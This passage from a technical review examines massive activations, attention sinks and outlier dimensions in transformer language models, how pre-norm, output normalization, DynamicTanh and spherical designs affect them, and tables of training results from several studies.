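The paper prints the last expression as $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos(s,h)$, which drops the square. At a width of 4,096, a random direction gives an output of about $\lambda_k$, because $\cos^2$ averages $1/d$, while a vector that points exactly along $s$ gives $4096\lambda_k$. The printed formula would give a ratio of only 64 between an aligned vector and a typical random one. With $\lambda_k = 1$, a cosine of 0.1 gives an output of 41 and a cosine of 0.5 gives 1,024, so only tokens well aligned with $s$ become spike tokens.

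The spike coordinates share nearly the same $s$, which explains why they become massive together and in fixed proportions. In the Llama 2 7B layer that Mingjie Sun and colleagues tabulated, the four largest values are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, which fit this well. If these are two coordinates on each of two spike tokens, the ratio between the coordinates is 1.69 on one token and 1.68 on the other, although the first token's values are more than three times as large. RMSNorm then removes the threefold difference between the tokens and keeps the ratio between the coordinates.

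Shangwen Sun and colleagues expected the details of this account to differ in models other than Llama 2 7B. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption about SiLU by comparing its input and output vectors for first tokens at the injecting block. If SiLU returned its input unchanged, both numbers in the table would be 1.

| Model | Cosine | Length after ÷ length before |
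|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

The assumption fails badly in the two Qwen-based models, but the output still grows quadratically. Mao and colleagues prove that if one coordinate $x$ of the block input grows while the others stay fixed, SiLU switches some hidden units off and passes the rest almost unchanged, so the output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector. The formula with $\cos^2$ gives the same spike for $s$ and $-s$, but the approximation can't hold for both because reversing $h$ reverses the inputs to SiLU. In each of the six models, the coordinate triggers massive activations with one sign only.

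In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 of the block input triggers the massive activations. In one example text, it was 8.8 on the first token and between −0.8 and 1.0 on the others, while no other coordinate of the first token's block input reached 2. When coordinate 894 is large, a single column of $W_{\text{down}}$ determines almost the whole output, and that column has the shape of the massive activations. Mao and colleagues also tested random block inputs. When they moved the largest value to coordinate 894, the output had massive activations, but moving it to either of two other coordinates had no such effect.

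The single coordinate and the direction $s$ may be two descriptions of the same thing. If $s$ lies almost along one coordinate axis, a large value in that coordinate aligns $h$ with $s$.

### Why almost any first token becomes a spike token

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent became spike tokens. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose embeddings had hardly changed from their initial values, probably because they seldom appeared in training. In later positions, the same vocabulary tokens rarely became spike tokens.

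The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weights are always 1. Each early attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the first token's normalized vector in every text. Training can shape these maps to turn nearly any embedding toward $s$. Later tokens receive a mixture of other tokens' values, which changes with the text.

Periods and newlines reach $s$ through a close approximation of this isolation. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the vector of gains, so much of their length lies in coordinates with high gains. This puts them toward the long axes of the ellipsoid and makes their block inputs unusually long. Many early attention heads then attend from each of these tokens mostly to itself, much as they must at the first position.

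Mingjie Sun and colleagues suggest why massive activations appear at these tokens. Every training text has a first token, and all later tokens can attend to it. Delimiters carry little meaning, so overwriting them loses little information. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers don't test either one directly in their paper.

### What the RMSNorm gain contributes

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* finds that the jump starts slightly earlier, in the RMSNorm just before the injecting feed-forward block. In Qwen3-4B, this RMSNorm's output for the first token is about as long as for other tokens up to layer 6, but much longer at layer 7. RMSNorm's division gives every vector length $\sqrt{d}$ before the gain is applied, so the difference must come from the gain. The paper confirms that the first token has an unusually large share of its squared length in high-gain coordinates.

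A moderate difference at this step becomes a large one after the block. Suppose a few coordinates have a gain of 4 and all the others have a gain of 0.5. A token with 1 percent of its squared length in the high-gain coordinates gives a block input of length $0.64\sqrt{d}$. A token with 20 percent there gives an input of length $1.84\sqrt{d}$, which is 2.9 times as long. For the same alignment with the trigger direction, a quadratic block would then produce an output about 8 times as large.

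The papers agree that a feed-forward block in one or two early layers produces the spike. Shangwen Sun and colleagues fold the gain into the weights, so their $S_k$ already includes any contribution from the gain. The locations also match. Layer 7 of Qwen3-8B contains block 14, and layer 4 of Qwen2.5-7B contains block 8, the first of the two injecting blocks in the table above. The layer that Mao and colleagues found in QwQ-32B also matches the one *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* gives for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a closely related model.

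Reports differ on where the jump occurs in Llama 3.1 8B. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* puts it at layer 6 in the base model and layer 7 in the instruction-tuned one. Mao and colleagues found it at layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned version of the base model. Fine-tuning seems unlikely to move the jump by four layers, so the mismatch probably comes from the criteria used to locate it. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output with a value above 100, while *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* looks for a large increase over the previous layer.

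Removing the feed-forward block from layer 7 of Qwen3-4B still leaves elevated values in the middle layers, but they fade with depth. Removing the RMSNorm before that block leaves a massive activation that persists at a much smaller size. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* concludes that the feed-forward block is the main cause of the massive activation and that the normalization regulates its scale. That seems right, but removing an RMSNorm removes both the division and the gain, so this test doesn't isolate the gain's effect.

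The paper also reports that after layer 7, the first token's vector keeps nearly the same length and direction across different tasks and inputs of 10 to over 1,000 tokens. Varying the text length is a weak test in a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, because later text can't affect the first token's vector. Only the choice of first token could change it.

Its proposed remedy sets the coordinates with the largest gains to zero in the first token's input to later attention blocks. Doing this to a tenth of the coordinates raised the average over five benchmarks only slightly, from 64.4 to 64.9 percent, and the paper gives two different baselines for one of the five. Zeroing the coordinates with the largest values instead cut accuracy on ARC-C, a set of science questions, from 86.7 to 29.1 percent. Since the effects differ so much, the largest gains before attention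 can't sit mainly on the spike coordinates, which weakens the paper's claim that this gain amplifies the components that already dominate.

### Two spikes on a sphere of 4,096 dimensions

Consider a residual vector with 4,096 coordinates. Two are spikes of 1,000 and 500, and the other 4,094 are each 1 or −1, depending on the token. Its length is

$$\|x\| = \sqrt{1000^2 + 500^2 + 4094} \approx 1120$$

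RMSNorm multiplies the vector by $64/1120 = 0.057$.

| | Residual vector | Standardized vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coordinate | ±1 | ±0.057 |
| First spike | 1,000 | 57 |
| Second spike | 500 | 29 |
| Length | 1,120 | 64 |

The standardized vector has length 64, so it lies exactly on the sphere. But its 4,094 ordinary coordinates together hold only 0.3 percent of the squared length. On a token without spikes, RMSNorm would make each of these coordinates ±1, which is 17.5 times larger.

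Now take two such tokens with unrelated content. Without spikes, the cosine between them would be close to 0, typically within 0.016. With the same two spikes, it is

$$\cos = \frac{1000^2 + 500^2}{1000^2 + 500^2 + 4094} = 0.997$$

Their directions differ by less than 5 degrees instead of about 90. LayerNorm would hardly help. The spikes raise the mean of the coordinates to only 0.37, and the vector is within about a degree of perpendicular to the uniform direction, so the spikes still dominate the vector's direction after the mean is subtracted.

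Trained models are more extreme than this example. The average spikes in Llama 2 7B are 2,557 and −1,507. If a spike token's other coordinates were near the median of 0.2, RMSNorm would reduce them to about 0.004. Mingjie Sun and colleagues plotted these vectors in layer 3 and saw almost no nonzero values apart from two. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the cosine similarities between different spike tokens in Llama 2 7B varied before the injecting block and approached 1 after it.

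Spikes also make a token's direction hard to change. In this example, an update perpendicular to an ordinary token's vector and equal to it in length turns that vector by 45 degrees. The same update turns the spike token's vector by about 3 degrees. The spike token's content is still in the residual stream, with every ordinary coordinate at its original size, and normalization restores it to its usual scale once late blocks cancel the spikes.

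### How a nearly constant vector supports attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In models with massive activations, the sink is usually a spike token. Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2, and attention concentrates on the tokens that have them from layer 3 on.

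An attention head computes a key by multiplying the block input by its key matrix. For the spike token above, with the gain folded in, the key is approximately

$$k \approx 57\,w_1 + 29\,w_2$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the columns of the key matrix that act on the two spike coordinates. Apart from the encoding of position, this key is almost the same for every spike token in every text. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the keys of sink tokens usually span only one or two dimensions of the head's space.

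The spike vector is also almost perpendicular to the ordinary standardized vectors, with a cosine of about 0.02 in the example. A head can therefore learn to give the spike token a high score without raising the scores of ordinary tokens. The spike token acts as a sink in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to its fixed key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, but not in other heads.

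The fixed key can draw most of the attention without a very high score. In the models that Mingjie Sun and colleagues examined, ordinary tokens mostly had negative scores and spike tokens had slightly positive ones. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so if a spike token has a score of 1 and 99 ordinary tokens each have a score of −5, the spike token gets about 80 percent of the attention.

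The spike token's contribution to the attention output is also nearly constant, because its value vector comes from the same block input. Mingjie Sun and colleagues split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from spike tokens and the part from the rest. The spike tokens' part was nearly identical at every position, so it acts like a learned bias. They also trained a small GPT-2 model with an explicit bias of this kind, by adding a learned key and value to each head. It performed as well as the standard model and developed no massive activations, while a model with an added sink token still developed them. This is fairly good evidence that massive activations serve a function in attention, although they tested this only at GPT-2 size.

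Sinks can also exist without spikes. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained models that had hardly any massive activations but kept their sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* argues that massive activations cause sinks, but it also shows a sink in the attention block of layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. That block runs before the feed-forward block that produces the spike, so the spike can't have caused that sink.

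Mao and colleagues tested the connection by overwriting coordinate 894 of the first token's input to the injecting block in Llama 3.2 1B. This coordinate is normally 8.8, and the first token receives 89 percent of the attention in the next layer. Setting it to −7.5 or lower reduced this share to about 46 percent. Some of the remaining attention is unavoidable in short texts because the first few tokens have little else to attend to. In a ten-token sentence, even attention would give the first token 29 percent.

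However, giving the first token an ordinary value in this coordinate did not weaken its sink. Ordinary tokens had values between −0.8 and 1.0 in the example text, and the sink stayed at full strength for every value from −2.5 upward. Either other coordinates also help trigger the massive activation, or the sink doesn't fully depend on that activation. Mao and colleagues' claim that this one coordinate controls the spike is too strong for the first token of real text.

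### One shared coordinate raises every cosine

Outlier dimensions bring ordinary tokens closer together as well. Suppose every token has the same value $a$ in one coordinate and random values of size 1 in the others. The cosine between two tokens is then about

$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + d - 1}$$

| Shared value $a$ (for $d = 4096$) | Typical cosine between two tokens |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.09 |
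| 64 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.91 |

With a shared value of 64, every pair of tokens has a cosine near 0.5, even though the tokens agree in only one of 4,096 coordinates. A researcher who sees only the average cosine could wrongly conclude that the model gives all tokens similar meanings.

The outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B could have a noticeable effect. Gupta and colleagues measured an average residual length of 44 in this model. At that length, a coordinate of size 6 accounts for about 2 percent of the squared length, and ten of them would account for 19 percent. If all ten had the same sign on every token, they would raise the cosines to about 0.19. This estimate is rough because a dimension can meet the outlier definition with values above 6 on just 6 percent of the tokens, and signs can differ.

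A spike token, by contrast, barely changes the average cosine. In a text of 100 tokens, one spike token is in only 2 percent of token pairs, and its cosine with ordinary tokens is close to zero.

### Effective dimension and the Llama 3 discrepancy

Effective dimension is the number of directions that account for most of the variation between vectors. Researchers usually estimate it with principal component analysis (PCA), by counting how many perpendicular directions of greatest variance are needed to reach, say, 90 percent of the total. A coordinate with the same large value on every token raises the cosines between vectors but doesn't change the effective dimension, because PCA first subtracts the average vector. If the coordinate instead varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 200, while the other 4,095 each have a standard deviation of 1, a single direction accounts for 91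 percent of the variance.

Massive activations in a single token can have the same effect. If one token in 100 has the spikes from the worked example, about 75 percent of the variance lies along the spike direction. With one in 1,000, the share is still 23 percent.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) applied PCA to the residual vectors of words in complete sentences. In GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, the effective dimension collapsed in the middle layers and recovered in the last few, which resembles the rise and fall of massive activations. In BERT, DeBERTa, Gemma, Llama and OLMo 2, it declined gradually. The largest coordinate was about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B.

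The Llama figure conflicts with other measurements. Gupta and colleagues found a residual vector of length 549 in the same model. If no coordinate exceeds 40, a vector that long needs at least 189 coordinates near that limit. But Shangwen Sun and colleagues identified three spike coordinates in Llama 3 8B. If those three held nearly all of the length, the largest would have to be at least 317.

The conflict probably comes from which tokens were recorded. Li and Subramani recorded vectors only at the words they were studying. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special start token before the text, and this token becomes the spike token but isn't a word, so their data would have missed it. Qwen2.5 has no such token by default, so the first word of a sentence takes the first position and becomes a spike token in their data.

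The same explanation fits most of the paper's other models. GPT-2 and Pythia also add no start token by default, whereas BERT and Gemma do. OLMo 2 may be a separate case, because it normalizes each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. If this explanation is right, the split between collapsing and gradual models mostly reflects whether the tokenizer adds a start token. Rerunning the Qwen2.5 measurement without the first word of each sentence would test this, but the paper doesn't report such a run.

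The ordinary tokens can still carry grammatical information despite the collapse. Li and Subramani trained linear classifiers to read features such as tense and number from the same vectors. For English, the classifiers' accuracy stayed near 90 to 100 percent at every layer.

### What the usual repairs fix and hide

The simplest fix is to drop the first token, which removes the largest distortion from average lengths and from PCA in models where only the first token spikes, such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B. This isn't enough for Llama 2 7B or Mixtral, where other tokens spike too. It is safer to exclude tokens by the size of their largest coordinate and to report how many were excluded. But dropping spike tokens also removes the vectors that receive most of the attention in many heads, so the remaining data leave out some of what the blocks use.

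Standardizing the coordinates is the better correction for outlier dimensions. It subtracts each coordinate's mean over all tokens and divides by its standard deviation. This removes any value shared by every token and keeps high-variance coordinates from counting more than others. The resulting cosines show whether tokens are similar in many coordinates or only in one.

Cosines computed from standardized coordinates, however, differ from the cosines between the vectors the model uses. Its attention scores and feed-forward blocks use the original coordinates, where an outlier dimension can have a large effect. Standardizing also enlarges coordinates that barely vary, which may contain little besides noise.

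Standardizing before removing the spike tokens can make them look almost normal. If one token in 100 has a spike, that token's standardized value in the spike coordinate is about 10, whether the spike was 500 or 50,000. With two spike coordinates out of 4,096, the spikes then hold under 5 percent of the token's squared length, down from 99.7 percent in the vector the block received. Standardizing also shrinks a difference of 2 between ordinary tokens in the coordinate with the 1,000 spike to 0.02, because the spike has inflated the standard deviation to about 100.

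Rotating the residual stream, as QuaRot does, also hides the spikes. A suitable rotation spreads the two spikes from the worked example over all 4,096 coordinates, at about 17 each. No coordinate is massive any more, which makes the vector easier to store with few bits. But the rotation leaves the vector's norm at 1,120 and its cosine with the other spike token at 0.997.

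## Training experiments that change the normalization

Training matched models with different normalizations can test whether pre-norm causes the growth and the massive activations, but few of these comparisons change only the normalization.

### Normalizing what each block adds

Kim and colleagues trained post-norm, pre-norm and output-normalized models with 400 million, 1.5 billion and 3.2 billion parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained every model on 30 billion tokens and used five random seeds per design. Pre-norm did best with a learning rate of 0.002 at every size, so they used that rate for output normalization too.

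They tracked the variance of the residual stream in the 1.5B models during training. In the pre-norm model, it grew about linearly with depth at initialization, but exponentially after training on a few billion tokens. The exponential pattern is therefore something the model learns. With output normalization, growth stayed close to linear throughout. If a normalized update has variance $\beta_0$ and is uncorrelated with the stream, each block simply adds that amount:

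$$\mathrm{Var}(x_{l+1}) \approx \mathrm{Var}(x_l) + \beta_0$$

Some of the pre-norm growth could come from spike tokens. At a width of 2,048, a single coordinate of 1,000 adds about 490 to its token's variance. In a text of 100 tokens, this raises the average variance by about 5 if the average includes that token.

The output-normalized models also scored higher. The table gives the average score on five benchmarks of common sense and school science, and the loss on held-out web text.

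| Parameters | Score, pre-norm | Score, output normalization | Loss, pre-norm | Loss, output normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M | 49.7 | 51.6 | 3.43 | 3.34 |
| 1.5B | 53.7 | 56.6 | 3.29 | 3.18 |
| 3.2B | 56.7 | 58.6 | 3.20 | 3.11 |

Kim and colleagues excluded diverged runs from the scores, and most of those were pre-norm, so the table understates how often pre-norm failed. The pre-norm runs that finished varied widely. On HellaSwag at 3.2B, their standard deviation across seeds was 2.3 points, compared with 0.2 for output normalization. Part of the gap in the averages may come from pre-norm runs that became unstable without diverging.

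The difference in stability has a plausible explanation in the gradients. Let $h$ be the vector inside a feed-forward block just before the last weight matrix $W$, and $a = Wh$ the block's output. In a pre-norm model, the gradient for $W$ is proportional to $\|h\|$, so one extreme activation can cause a huge weight update. With output normalization and a gain of $\gamma$, Kim and colleagues prove that the gradient is at most proportional to

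$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\|h\|}{\|a\|}$$

Doubling $h$ also doubles $a$, so this ratio doesn't change. Their output-normalized runs did have fewer gradient spikes.

Unlike pre-norm, their design also normalizes the embeddings. To isolate the effect of normalizing the outputs, they ran a version without embedding normalization and with every output gain fixed at 1. It still had a lower loss and fewer gradient spikes than pre-norm, so normalizing the outputs helps on its own.

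Learnable gains did slightly better than gains fixed at 1. With fixed gains, the deeper layers changed the direction of the residual stream less. This is expected from the geometry, because every update has length $\sqrt{d}$ while the residual stream gets longer with depth. A learnable gain lets a deep block add a longer update.

### What the growth bounds prove

Kan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, derive limits on this growth that hold for trained models. Consider a model with $D$ layers, and let $X_0$ hold the embeddings of $n$ tokens. With output normalization, the average absolute size of a coordinate at the end is at most

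$$\frac{\|X_0\|}{\sqrt{nd}} + 2D\,(\gamma_{\max} + \beta_{\max})$$

where $\gamma_{\max}$ and $\beta_{\max}$ are the largest output gain and bias in absolute value. The average size can therefore grow at most linearly with depth, and the variance at most quadratically. The linear variance that Kim and colleagues describe is what orthogonal updates of fixed length would give, while the quadratic limit corresponds to aligned ones.

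For pre-norm without weight decay, they prove that the optimal updates have no upper limit. The reason is that the training loss doesn't penalize long updates, so solutions with arbitrarily long ones are allowed. This doesn't show that training actually finds such solutions. With weight decay, the limit becomes

$$\frac{(1 + C)^D}{\sqrt{nd}}\,\|X_0\|$$

where $C$ depends on the strength of the decay.

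Kan and colleagues' exponential upper limit seems looser than necessary, and it isn't evidence that growth is exponential. Because pre-norm blocks read normalized inputs, the stream grows at most linearly here too if a single limit holds for the weights and gains in all layers. Sustained exponential growth requires weights or gains that increase with depth, as Heimersheim and Turner found in GPT-2 XL. In the GPT-2 XL that Kan and colleagues trained, growth stayed below their exponential limit.

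Their training runs support the stability claim. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, one of five pre-norm runs diverged with weight decay and three of five without it. No output-normalized run diverged in either case, while all five runs with no normalization did.

However, output normalization gave almost no advantage in loss when pre-norm trained properly. The table shows the losses of the largest models in four studies. The studies used different texts, so losses can only be compared within a row.

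| Study | Parameters | Pre-norm | Output normalization | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 3.2B | 3.20 | 3.11 | −0.09 |
| Shangwen Sun and colleagues | 7B | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.77B | 2.87 | 2.84 | −0.02 |
| Kan and colleagues | 1.5B | 2.88 | 2.89 | +0.01 |

Kan and colleagues used settings tuned for pre-norm, which may have slightly hurt output normalization's results. Kim and colleagues report by far the largest benefit, but their pre-norm runs were near instability, and some diverged. Output normalization probably helps mainly by making training more reliable, and probably lowers loss by at most a few hundredths when pre-norm training goes smoothly.

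### Massive activations under four normalizations

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested whether massive activations depend on the normalization. Their baseline was a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096. They give the training budget as 100 billion tokens, but their appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which is 10 billion.

They measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better), the largest activation, and the sink ratio. The sink ratio is the share of attention heads in which one token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of the attention on average.

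| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich with query-key normalization | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Output normalization, also called Sandwich, caps how much a single block can add to any coordinate, because no coordinate of a standardized vector can exceed $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 here. With an output gain of 1, a value of 3,818 would need nearly the maximum contribution from 60 of the model's 64 blocks. Training can raise the gain, which raises the cap.

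The third design keeps the output normalization but normalizes only the queries and keys instead of the whole block input. The other computations use the raw residual stream, much as in OLMo 2, so this isn't a pre-norm model. A spike can no longer shrink the other coordinates throughout the block's input, and the spikes almost vanish.

DynamicTanh replaces vector rescaling with a function applied to each coordinate separately. It multiplies the coordinate by a learned number and then applies tanh, which squeezes any value into the range from −1 to 1. The results lie inside a box rather than on a sphere.

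The spike token from the earlier example has coordinates of 1,000 and 500 and 4,094 others of ±1. RMSNorm gives the two spikes 99.7 percent of the squared length. If DynamicTanh halves each coordinate before applying tanh, the spikes become 1 and the others ±0.46, so the spikes account for only 0.2 percent. With DynamicTanh, a huge value therefore can't make the block input nearly constant, so it is less useful to the model.

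How badly the largest activation distorts the sphere also depends on the size of the other coordinates. If an output-normalized model has made 64 orthogonal updates with a gain of 1, a typical coordinate has size 8 and the vector has length 512. A coordinate of 520 added to that vector would hold about half of the squared length, while a coordinate of 92 would hold only 3 percent. The 520 in the sandwich model could therefore still be a serious distortion, and the ratio of spike length to total length would be a better measure than the largest activation alone.

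Other training choices change the spikes too. Removing weight decay raised the largest activation from 3,818 to 12,275, lowered the sink ratio to 33.8 percent, and worsened perplexity to 10.4. Doubling the training tokens from 100 to 200 billion lowered the largest activation to 1,848 and raised the sink ratio to 63.3 percent. Spikes and sinks moved in opposite directions in both experiments, which is evidence that spikes aren't what makes sinks strong.

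The feed-forward block produces the spikes, but its design mattered less than that role suggests. With GeLU, an older design that doesn't multiply two branches together, the largest activation was 3,369. A model with only attention blocks still reached 637, though the value built up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

### Why sinks survive without spikes

One explanation for attention sinks is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. A head with nothing useful to contribute still has to attend to something, and attending to a sink does no harm. Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested this explanation with gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned factor, so the model can reduce the output directly.

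| Gate | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| From the current vector, one per channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| From the current vector, one per head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| From the current vector, one per token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| From the original token embedding | 10.0 | 31.1% | 1,966 |
| Fixed, one per channel | 10.1 | 42.2% | 1,922 |

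The gate removes most sinks only if it depends on the current vector and can differ between heads. This fits the explanation well, because different heads are useful in different contexts. The gated models also qualify the claim that spikes are an artifact of pre-norm. They are still pre-norm, yet their largest activations are around 200, so pre-norm allows spikes to accumulate but doesn't make them inevitable.

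A sink also requires a key that is distinguishable from the others, which is easier in heads with more dimensions. Shangwen Sun and colleagues varied the dimension of each head while keeping the total across heads the same. The sink ratio was 11.0 percent with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 46.0 percent with 32 heads of dimension 128.

Spikes can give attention heads a recognizable key, because normalization turns a spike token into a nearly constant vector. A head could also learn to recognize the first token from many coordinates of moderate size, because that token's vector doesn't depend on the rest of the text. In the DynamicTanh model, heads still used the first token as their sink. Shangwen Sun and colleagues attribute this to "alternative strategies" but don't identify them.

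Spikes can also exist without many sinks. When the researchers computed the training loss only from position 1,024 onward, in texts of up to 4,096 tokens, the sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent but the largest activation rose tenfold, to 38,470. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads focus on nearby text when the context is short. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it appears, because they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts and these models had never trained to predict tokens at such early positions.

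### Massive activations in a separate answer channel

Vemula (2026) reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. The residual stream serves both as working memory and as the vector from which the model predicts the next token. If massive activations are a makeshift solution to the conflict between these roles, giving each role its own stream should make them unnecessary.

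Vemula's design has a scratch stream $D$, which blocks can write to and partly erase, and a commitment stream $C$, which can only accumulate. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone. Block $l$ reads

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(D_{l-1} + \lambda_l \odot C_{l-1})$$

where $\lambda_l$ is a small learned weight. After the block has updated the scratch stream, the commitment stream becomes

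$$C_l = C_{l-1} + c_l\,P(D_l)$$

The gate $c_l$ lies between 0 and 1, and $P$ is a learned map that starts as the identity. The design keeps pre-norm's RMSNorm on every block input and adds no output normalization.

Vemula trained models with 160 and 290 million parameters, using one seed per design. The outlier ratio is the largest coordinate's average absolute value over all tokens, divided by the median of these averages across coordinates. Persistence is the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest. Start concentration is that coordinate's size on the first token divided by its average size on all tokens.

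| Vector (290M models) | Outlier ratio | Persistence | Start concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm stream | 28.3 | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Pre-norm with query-key normalization | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Scratch stream | 17.8 | 0.50 | 2.63 |
| Commitment stream | 7.0 | 0.58 | 3.36 |
| Commitment stream, stronger sparsity penalty | 6.3 | 0.96 | 4.69 |

The commitment stream developed an outlier that was strongest on the first token. A penalty that discouraged the model from opening the gate made this outlier more persistent and concentrated, not weaker. Vemula concludes that the model rebuilds massive activations wherever it reads its answer from, and that they therefore probably have a function.

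A simpler explanation is that the model copies the outliers from the scratch stream into the commitment stream. Everything in the commitment stream comes from the scratch stream through a map that is initialized as the identity, and both streams have their outlier in coordinate 22. The scratch stream still feeds normalized block inputs, so it can develop outliers for the same reason as any pre-norm stream. The result of the sparsity penalty may also be partly mechanical, because if the gate rarely opens, the commitment stream hardly changes between layers and its largest coordinate tends to stay the same.

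These outliers are also much smaller than the massive activations in large models. In the commitment stream, multiplying the outlier ratio by the start concentration gives a first-token value roughly 24 times the median, far below the 1,000 times that Mingjie Sun and colleagues require. In the standard model, the start concentration is 1.01, so the outlier is about as large on the first token as elsewhere, which makes it an outlier dimension rather than a massive activation in this report's sense.

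The two papers' results are compatible. When Shangwen Sun and colleagues changed the normalization or added a gate to attention, the largest values shrank. Outliers remained when Vemula kept the normalization but changed where the model's answer is read out. Both results would be expected if outliers arise from how blocks read the residual stream rather than from how the model makes its final prediction.

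Vemula distinguishes an outlier's size from its structure and argues that earlier work removed only the size. But in the same experiments, query-key normalization reduced the start concentration to 0.13, and perplexity stayed in the same narrow range as in the other designs (55.4 to 57.7). This suggests that models at this scale don't need the first-token pattern, even if standard models use it.

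### Holding the residual stream on a sphere

Output normalization limits how fast the stream grows but still lets it grow. Other designs fix its length. Loshchilov and colleagues proposed nGPT in 2024, which normalizes both a block's output $y$ and the resulting stream to length 1:

$$x \leftarrow \frac{x + \alpha \odot (y - x)}{\|x + \alpha \odot (y - x)\|}$$

In nGPT, the learned vector $\alpha$ controls how far the residual vector moves toward the block's output. Blocks read the residual vector without a separate normalization or gain, so their inputs lie on a sphere rather than an ellipsoid. nGPT also normalizes its weights and needs neither weight decay nor warm-up.

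Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025), in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, replace most of these divisions with multiplication by a constant, which is cheaper. This works because the length of a high-dimensional random vector is nearly predictable. If $x$ and $y$ are orthogonal and have length 1, and $\alpha$ is a single number, then

$$\|x + \alpha(y - x)\|^2 = 1 - 2\alpha + 2\alpha^2$$

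For $\alpha = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.82, so multiplying by $1/\sqrt{0.82} = 1.104$ restores the length to 1. The stream turns by 6.3 degrees.

The approximation is less accurate if updates are partly aligned with the stream. With a steady cosine of 0.1 and the same constant, the length would settle at about 2.2 instead of 1. It would still settle because each step shrinks the old vector before adding the update.

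Franke and colleagues compared the designs at 0.5 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens. The residual stream grew with depth in the standard model, stayed at constant length in nGPT and grew only slightly in their design. They report that their design converged about 40 percent faster than a pre-norm model with query-key normalization and took under 3 percent more time per step. It also matched or beat an nGPT model they trained themselves. The speed-up can't be credited to the stream's limited growth alone, because their design also constrains the weights and changes how the stream combines with each update.

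They suspect that later blocks in ordinary models write longer vectors through the gains of their input normalizations, because weight decay penalizes larger matrices.

### Choosing how far each block turns the stream

Two designs from 2026 change only the direction of the residual vector. GeoNorm, by Zheng and colleagues, first removes the part of a block's output that is parallel to the residual vector. It then rotates the residual vector toward the remaining part. The angle in radians is a learned step size times the length of the remaining part, divided by the length of the residual vector.

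Zhang and colleagues generalized this rule in a family called SpheretNorm, with the angle

$$\theta = p\,\arctan\frac{\beta}{p}$$

| Relative update $\beta$ | SpheretNorm, $p = 0.5$ | $p = 1$ | $p = 2$ | GeoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7° | 5.7° | 5.7° | 5.7° |
| 1 | 31.7° | 45.0° | 53.1° | 57.3° |
| 5 | 42.1° | 78.7° | 136.4° | 286.5° |

The rules match for small updates, but for large ones GeoNorm can rotate the vector past its target. Zhang and colleagues had to cap the angle at 45 degrees for $p = 2$ to keep training stable.

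The case $p = 1$ is the most informative about pre-norm. It amounts to adding the orthogonal part of the update and then restoring the stream to its old length. In a pre-norm model, the same orthogonal update turns the stream by exactly the same angle but also makes it longer.

Zhang and colleagues trained all these designs at 12, 24 and 36 layers (about 0.12, 0.35 and 0.77 billion parameters) in nanoGPT, a small open codebase. Every run used 6.55 billion tokens and the same random seed. The table shows validation losses on two collections of web text.

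| Design | FineWeb-Edu, 12 / 24 / 36 layers | OpenWebText, 12 / 24 / 36 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 3.07 / 2.98 / 2.87 | 3.06 / 4.72 / 2.88 |
| Output normalization | 3.09 / 2.95 / 2.84 | 3.09 / 2.97 / 2.85 |
| DynamicTanh | 3.62 / 3.02 / 2.87 | 3.56 / 3.04 / 2.87 |
| GeoNorm | 3.19 / 3.09 / 2.96 | 3.21 / 3.04 / 3.02 |
| SpheretNorm, $p = 1$ | 3.11 / 2.82 / 2.83 | 3.08 / 2.95 / 2.82 |

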